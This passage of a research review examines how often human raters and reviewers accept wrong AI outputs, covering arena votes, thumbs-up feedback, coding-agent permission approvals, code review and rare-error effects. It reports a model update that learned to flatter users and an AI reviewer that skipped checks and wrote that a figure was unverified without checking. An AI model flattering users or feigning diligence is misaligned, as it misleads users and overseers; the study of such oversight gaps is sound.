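Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and students to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The win rates fit this explanation, since the students favoured the stronger model more often than the voters did in both pairings. But the agreement rates show a clear gap only in the first pairing. In the second, one student agreed with the voters more often than with the other student.

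These disagreements don't give a false acceptance rate, because a vote only records which answer the voter preferred, and that answer may still be wrong. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that careless votes are also hard to identify, since a random vote looks the same as a considered vote between two answers of similar quality. It suggests asking voters to explain their choices, which might discourage careless voting.

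Arena voters have become more willing to choose "both are bad", the closest option the site has to a rejection. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that didn't change between May 2023 and August 2024. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, although the site identifies voters by network address, which several people may share. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change.

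Raters' readiness to accept an answer can therefore shift even if the task stays the same. Voters may have become warier of everything, or they may have got better at noticing real flaws. Chen and colleagues count both as becoming "pickier", and the two can't be told apart from the votes alone.

### Users who click approval

Ordinary users rate replies under even looser conditions. They choose which replies to rate, and they can give a thumbs-up without judging whether the reply is correct. OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how relying on such feedback can mislead a developer.

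An April 2025 update to OpenAI's model made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

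The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well whether or not its replies were better. The expert testers, by contrast, spent significant time with each new model, and some sensed a problem, though they didn't explicitly identify it as sycophancy.

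OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new reward based on user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data, may have combined to weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. The company published no test of the update without the new reward, and the case concerns agreeableness more than factual errors. It is good evidence that users' approval can mislead a developer, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers users accepted.

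Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* found that users rarely open the sources cited in AI search summaries. It analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, using an app they had agreed to install. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

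The summaries may not have caused the difference between 8% and 15%, because longer searches and questions were more likely to produce a summary. Pew Research Center also had to repeat the searches in April to see what the pages contained, and some summaries may have changed by then. Neither problem seems likely to explain a rate as low as 1%. But someone who doesn't open a source hasn't necessarily believed the summary. They may have ignored it, known the answer already or not cared enough to check.

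Users of AI agents also approve actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can ask for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so they don't approve everything by habit. Plans appear less often than permission requests and affect more of the work, which may give users a stronger reason to read them.

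The 97% covers only requests that users still see. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check.

### Professionals who sign off work

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of professional review. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and colleagues can comment on it, approve it or ask for corrections before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

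| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09. Total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5. He and colleagues conclude that the load on each reviewer doubled, but that figure includes pull requests that no person reviewed. Excluding those, each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many as before ($3.1 \times 68/89 \div 1.5$), assuming that the number of reviewers per pull request stayed the same.

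Reviewers handled the increase mostly by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company's target also counted only merged work, so it gave nobody a reason to reject a change.

These figures don't show that reviewers were laxer with AI-written code than with other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get human review and received about 9% more comments. They also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, but that time includes waiting, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

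Studies of other projects are similarly mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in 224 organisations typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 points. The gap disappeared when weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific people. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those written by people.

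### Why flat revert rates prove little

Reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests at the company. That share might have risen if reviewers had started to miss more faults. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as "essentially flat", although they report in a footnote that it drifted down from 91% to 85%.

A stable revert rate doesn't prove that review stayed as good, because it depends on how many changes are faulty, how many of those reviewers accept, and how many of the accepted faults somebody later finds and reverts. Here are three invented cases with the same result:

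| | Faulty changes per 100 | Share accepted by reviewers | Share of accepted faults later reverted | Reverts per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 10 | 40% | 50% | 2 |
| Worse review, fewer faults found later | 10 | 80% | 25% | 2 |
| Worse review, fewer faulty changes | 5 | 80% | 50% | 2 |

The false acceptance rate doubles in the second and third cases, but the revert rate doesn't change. The second case is a real possibility at this company, since people who read less of the code before merging may also be slower to notice its faults afterwards. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues looked for extra repairs after AI-written changes and found none, but they couldn't tell whether a repair involved the same files.

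Rapid growth can also lower the revert rate. If faults take a month to appear and the number of pull requests doubles in that month, the rate divides reverts from the smaller earlier group by the size of the larger new one. He and his colleagues accept that reverts miss many defects, and claim only that they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality.

People may have commented less because the AI reviewers had already caught routine faults, so fewer comments don't prove that review became worse, either.

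### Missing gold labels

None of these field records has a gold label for each output, so the false acceptance rate can't be calculated from them. The approval rate doesn't help much, especially when errors are rare. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a Claude Code user who caught every dangerous command would have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than one who caught none.

Anthropic got around this by planting errors in a separate test. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one permission request replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it, a false acceptance rate of 86.4%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This could be a sign of fatigue, but the people who reach 50 requests may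 also be those who click through them fastest.

Developers can instead count the errors that are discovered after approval, but these are a biased sample. Suppose reviewers accept 100 faulty programs, of which 80 crash and 20 give slightly wrong figures. If users report half of the crashes but only one in 20 of the wrong figures, the developer will learn of 40 crashes and one wrong figure. Wrong figures make up a fifth of the accepted errors but only about 2% of the known ones. A developer who trained reviewers on the known errors would teach them to look for crashes.

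A random audit avoids this bias, provided that it includes rejected outputs as well as approved ones. If $p$ is the share approved, $w_A$ the share of approved outputs that the audit finds wrong and $w_R$ the same share for rejected outputs, the false acceptance rate is

$$F = \frac{p\,w_A}{p\,w_A + (1-p)\,w_R}.$$

Suppose that raters approve 97% of outputs, and an audit finds errors in 2% of the approved outputs and 60% of the rejected ones. The raters accepted 52% of all the wrong outputs, even though the error rate among approved outputs was low. The auditors need more time or better sources than the raters had, or they may miss the same errors and report too low a rate.

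## How far the study results carry into deployment

A developer without gold labels to check its own raters' verdicts might use a false acceptance rate measured in an experiment. This works only if the experiment's conditions resemble the developer's. The table lists the conditions in some of the main experiments described earlier.

| Study | Time limit | Raters | Means of checking | Pay | Share wrong | Origin of the errors | Gold label |
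|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | 3 minutes | 35 screened freelancers | The passage | $3 if right, $1.50 if wrong | Half | Language models' own | Three to five untimed readers |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | 10 minutes | 10 screened students | Running the code | $1 to $9 | Half | Language models' own | Full test suite |
| Irons and colleagues | None | 162 people from Prolific | Article, passages or AI explanation | $12 an hour | 30% | An AI told to write plausible wrong answers | One of the researchers |
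| Marcoccia and colleagues, with stakes | None | People from Prolific | Memory | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | Nearly all | An AI's own, on questions chosen to make it err | Researchers' answer key |
| Shaw and Nave | None or 30 seconds | Laboratory and online participants | Working out the puzzle | A bonus in one study | Random for each puzzle | A chatbot told to give the tempting answer | The puzzle's solution |
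| Michael and colleagues, one adviser | None | 19 people, mostly debaters | Quotations chosen by the adviser | Hourly, with a ranked score | Half | An adviser assigned the wrong answer | Untimed readers |

Most of these choices probably make the measured rate lower than it would be in real use.

| Choice | Measured rate compared with real use | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | Lower than where raters must hurry | Fairly high |
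| Members of the public as raters | Higher than for professionals in their own field | Low, because experts also accept many errors |
| Source on the screen or a click away | Lower | Fairly high |
| Extra pay for right verdicts | Lower | Low, because a bonus alone sometimes made no difference |
| Many wrong outputs | Lower | Moderate |
| Planted errors | Lower than for errors that survived training against raters | Moderate |
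| Screening out careless raters | Lower | High |
| Tasks with a checkable answer | Lower | Low, because researchers often pick deceptive items |
| Imperfect gold labels | Could be either | Low |

Errors in the gold labels can make the measured false acceptance rate too high or too low. Suppose that ten of 100 answers labelled wrong are actually right, and that raters accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The measured rate is then 36% instead of 30%. Labels can also mark wrong answers as right. Raters are likely to find these errors the hardest to see too, so leaving them out makes the measured rate too low.

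Papers don't always include the details readers need to judge such effects. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, includes a checklist for comparisons with people. The checklist covers how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard and found that the reports gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and left out a few entirely.

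Anyone reusing a false acceptance rate also needs to know the share of wrong outputs, whether raters knew that share, where the errors came from, how many raters the screening removed, and the false rejection rate. Most of the papers cited here omit at least one of these. For example, neither Vasconcelos and colleagues nor Swaroop and colleagues report how people treated correct suggestions, and Irons and colleagues don't say how many participants they replaced.

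### When wrong answers are rare

At least 30% of outputs were wrong in most experiments in the table, and about 20% to 25% were wrong in some others, such as the maze and used-car studies. Error rates in deployment can be far lower. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, treats about 2% as a realistic share of invented citations in papers submitted to a publication venue.

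The difference matters even if raters behave in exactly the same way. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article accepted about 26% of wrong answers, and people with an AI's explanation accepted about 60%. Here are the results of applying those rates, together with the two groups' false rejection rates of 9% and 2%, to 1,000 answers:

| | 30% of answers wrong | 2% of answers wrong |
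|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted, full article | 78 | 5 |
| Wrong answers accepted, AI explanation | 180 | 12 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong, full article | 10.9% | 0.6% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong, AI explanation | 20.8% | 1.2% |

In the bottom right-hand cell, a developer who audits only the accepted answers finds that almost 99% of them are right, even though the raters missed 12 of the 20 errors. The low number of accepted errors is reassuring if all errors are about equally harmful. It is less reassuring if a single error can be very harmful, or if the developer trains a model on the verdicts, because training would then reward 60% of the model's wrong answers.

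However, raters probably behave differently when errors are rare. Psychologists have studied this with visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. Missing a target corresponds to a false acceptance. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same pattern with road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions. Training doesn't remove it, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff.

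The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of trials with many targets, and giving feedback on them, helped people find more rare targets, and this also increased false alarms.

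Adding raters may not help either. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not, knowing the proportion of cancerous cells in each block. When that proportion was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting corrects errors only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

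### Why rarity could raise false acceptance

Part of the effect may be a sensible adjustment. In the signal detection model introduced earlier, a rater who wants to be right as often as possible should set the acceptance bias at

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{b}{1-b},$$

where $b$ is the error base rate and $d'$ is discrimination. For a rater with a $d'$ of 2, this gives a false acceptance rate of 28% and a false rejection rate of 8% when 30% of answers are wrong. Those figures are close to the 26% and 9% for people with the full article in the CSIRO experiment, though the match could be a coincidence.

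If only 2% of answers are wrong, the same rater would be most accurate when accepting 83% of the wrong answers, and would then be right 98.2% of the time. Under the stricter standard from the first case, accuracy would be 91.9%, because the rater would reject many correct answers. A bonus for accuracy would therefore reward raters for accepting most of the errors. In 1,000 answers, they would accept about 17 of the 20 wrong ones, compared with about 85 of 300 in the first case. The number of accepted errors falls by more than three quarters even though the false acceptance rate triples.

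Raters may also put in less effort. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of still not having found an error after $V$ minutes is $e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. An accepted error costs $C$ minutes of later work, and repairing one costs $R$ minutes. A rater who wants to minimise the total expected time should check for

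$$V = \kappa \ln\frac{b}{b_0} \quad\text{minutes, where}\quad b_0 = \frac{\kappa}{C-R},$$

and shouldn't check at all if the error base rate $b$ is below $b_0$. Substituting this time into the search formula gives a false acceptance rate of $b_0/b$.

With Lijo's example values ($\kappa = 5$, $C = 600$ and $R = 10$), $b_0$ is about 0.85%. The false acceptance rate is 3% when 30% of outputs are wrong, 42% when 2% are wrong, and 100% when 0.85% or fewer are wrong. In each case, accepted errors make up about 0.85% of all outputs. A better model saves the rater time, but the output that passes review contains just as many errors until the rater stops checking. A rater who personally loses only an hour from an accepted error would stop checking once the share of wrong outputs fell to 10%.

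People may also stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If that also applies to raters, shorter sessions might help more than a larger bonus.

### Evidence from AI outputs

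The evidence on raters of AI outputs is much thinner. Lijo had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. The model could look up each figure, and Lijo told it that a lookup would take three minutes and an accepted error would waste ten hours. When Lijo told it truthfully that 2% of briefs contained an error, it checked no figures in about three quarters of the briefs. When the rate was 10% or more, it checked every figure.

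In another test, 12 of the 40 briefs (30%) contained an error. When the reviewer knew this rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it left wrong figures in nine of the 12, a false acceptance rate of 75%, or 22.5% of all briefs. The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors because it checked less.

Telling the model to treat the 3% figure as unverified didn't solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the figure was unverified but did not check anything.

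This study shows what happens when a reviewer *believes* that errors are rare. It can't show whether reviewers miss more errors when errors really are rare, because the briefs in the 2% condition contained no errors and those in the 5% condition contained only one. It also used a single AI model whose costs were spelled out, so it can't show how strongly people would react in deployment.

In Anthropic's test, 86.4% of testers approved the one dangerous command they saw. This test is closer to the situation people really face, but no group of testers saw dangerous commands often, so it can't show how much of the approval rate was due to how rare the commands were.

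The search experiments, both models and Lijo's results all suggest that studies with many wrong outputs understate false acceptance, but none of them gives a correction factor. A developer who measures raters' error rates on a calibration set with many wrong answers and applies them to a stream with few could therefore underestimate how many wrong answers raters accept.

### Planted errors and errors that survive training

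Researchers often plant errors because a capable model makes too few. The AI that Irons and colleagues used answered all 15 questions about the three articles correctly, so they asked it for plausible wrong answers and edited these to match the right ones in format and level of detail. Lijo's drafting model also made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

How often raters catch planted errors depends heavily on which kinds the researcher plants. Lijo's reviewer caught 89% of errors made by substituting another company's figure, which left the same number in the brief twice, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best found 71 errors and the worst 30. All the reviewers missed the same seven errors, each made by deleting information from a paper. A test set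 containing only inserted mistakes would therefore overstate how often reviewers catch errors. Litvak says it is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

The number of errors per document may matter too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test in which every altered paper contained four planted errors. The severity of the other three made no detectable difference to whether a reviewer found the fourth. But the test can't show whether reviewers would do worse on papers with only one planted error.

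Errors that survive training are different because raters' verdicts have already filtered them. Let $f$ be the chance that raters accept a particular error, and let $F$ be its average over all errors. If training keeps each error in proportion to how often raters accept it, the new false acceptance rate is

$$F' = \frac{\text{average of } f^2}{F} = F + \frac{\text{variance of } f}{F}.$$

If raters accept half of the errors 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, the false acceptance rate starts at 50% and rises to 68% after this filtering, although the raters haven't changed. If every error had a 50% chance of acceptance, the rate would stay at 50%. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, and it can also teach a model to argue better for the same error. But the formula shows why a varied set of planted errors can give a good estimate for an untrained model and a poor one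 for a model trained on those raters' verdicts.

Wen and colleagues found that, after RLHF, raters accepted 65% to 70% of wrong answers on reading tasks and 48% of wrong programs. These rates are more relevant to deployment than rates for planted errors, but the training set-up is disputed, which limits how far they can be relied on, especially for reading.

Marcoccia and colleagues used an AI's own errors, but they chose their film questions because their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right suppresses "I don't know" answers as strongly.

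### Raters whom the researchers removed

The CSIRO rates of 26% and 60% exclude people who didn't open the help. Irons and colleagues also discarded answers about any article a participant finished in under 30 seconds, and replaced anyone who lost two or more of the three articles under these rules.

Many users wouldn't pass this screening. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the accountancy firm EY in which fewer than one in three users said they verified AI-generated content. If 30% of raters opened the help and behaved like the CSIRO participants, and the other 70% accepted 90% of wrong answers, the overall false acceptance rate would be 71% with the article and 81% with the explanation. The gap would shrink from 34 points to ten because most raters would see neither. Getting raters to open the help may therefore reduce false acceptance more than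 choosing the better kind.

The screening was also looser for people with the full article, who had to open it only once because it covered all five answers. The screening may therefore have removed more careless people from the other two groups, leaving groups that were not comparable. If so, the true gap between explanations and the article could be larger than measured.

Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by screening raters before the experiment rather than during it, but the screening still affects the result. They kept 35 readers and dropped ten. If all ten would have accepted every wrong answer, including them would have raised the false acceptance rate in the first reading comparison from 41% to 54% before RLHF and from 65% to 73% after it. The increase after RLHF would then have been about 19 points instead of 24. Screening can lower both rates and still make the difference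 between them look larger.

These results could apply well to a company that trains and tests its raters, since it may screen them in a similar way. They are a poor guide to anonymous voters or ordinary users.

### Tasks chosen because the answer is known

Experiments on false acceptance need outputs that researchers can label as right or wrong, so they tend to use mazes, puzzles, programs with test suites and questions about a single document. In deployment, raters may also have to judge business advice, a summary of 50 sources or a research plan, and experts might need days to agree on whether such an output is right. A rater with less time than those experts would probably miss more errors, but nobody can measure how many without a reliable label.

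Irons and colleagues kept only questions that all three articles answered, which excluded errors where an AI invents a fact that the document doesn't contain. Such errors can occur in real data extraction, where the requested fact is sometimes missing. To catch one, a rater has to establish that the fact is missing, which can mean reading the whole document. Three retrieved passages would be weak evidence of that, so the good result for passages may not hold for such questions.

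Researchers also choose items that are unusually likely to mislead people. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and Si and colleagues used claims that people had written to fool readers. The measured rates of false acceptance may therefore be too high for routine requests with definite answers, though they may be too low for work that even experts find difficult to judge.

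### Conditions that work together

Most of the experiments varied one condition while holding the others fixed, so developers can't simply add up their effects. Here is an invented set of false acceptance rates for raters with different amounts of time and access:

| | One minute | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 60% | 57% |
| Long source | 55% | 20% |

More time would cut the rate at which raters accept wrong answers by three points in an experiment without the source, and the source would cut it by five points in an experiment where raters have only one minute. Adding these effects gives a predicted rate of 52% with both, but the actual rate is 20%, because raters need time to use the source.

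Interactions between factors are harder to predict. Marcoccia and colleagues varied AI advice and financial stakes, and expected the advice to weaken the effect of stakes on how often people declined to answer. It didn't clearly do so in any of three studies, but in two of them, stakes raised correctness only among people with AI advice.

The effect of pay may also depend on how often the AI is wrong. In the visual search experiments of *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, how common a target was had more influence than its reward when the two conflicted. People found rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. A developer with few wrong outputs might therefore get more from a large bonus for each error caught than from a flat bonus for each correct verdict, though raters would also need a penalty for rejecting correct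 answers.

A crossed design tests combinations of conditions directly by assigning raters to each one. Epping and colleagues used this design in a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The researchers varied the share of cancerous cells in the practice images with feedback (20% or 50%) and whether people gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability. The 50% share and the probability answers each reduced missed cancer cells. A developer could run the same experiment with AI outputs, using wrong answers in place of cancer cells.

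Interactions need larger samples than single effects do. If $N$ raters are split evenly over the four combinations of two conditions, and their individual false acceptance rates have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard errors are

$$\text{effect of one condition: } \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}, \qquad \text{interaction: } \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many raters as detecting a single effect of the same size. The CSIRO results imply a $\sigma$ of about 25 points. At that $\sigma$, an experiment would need about 784 raters to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a ten-point interaction.

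Testing more conditions doesn't have to require more than 784 raters. Five conditions with two settings each give 32 combinations, or about 25 raters per combination. Because every rater contributes to every comparison, 784 raters could still be enough to detect a ten-point interaction between any two conditions, averaged over the other three. The researchers would have to recruit experts and non-experts separately, since they can't assign expertise, and interactions among three or more conditions could make the averages harder to interpret.

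Most of the cost comes from using realistic error rates. To see five wrong answers, a rater must judge about 17 answers if 30% are wrong, but 250 if 2% are wrong. People took 46 seconds per answer with the full article. At that speed, the whole experiment would take about 170 hours of rating with a 30% error rate and 2,500 hours with a 2% error rate. At $12 an hour, that is roughly $2,000 or $30,000. Many academic groups would find $30,000 a large sum, but it is small for a company that trains frontier models.
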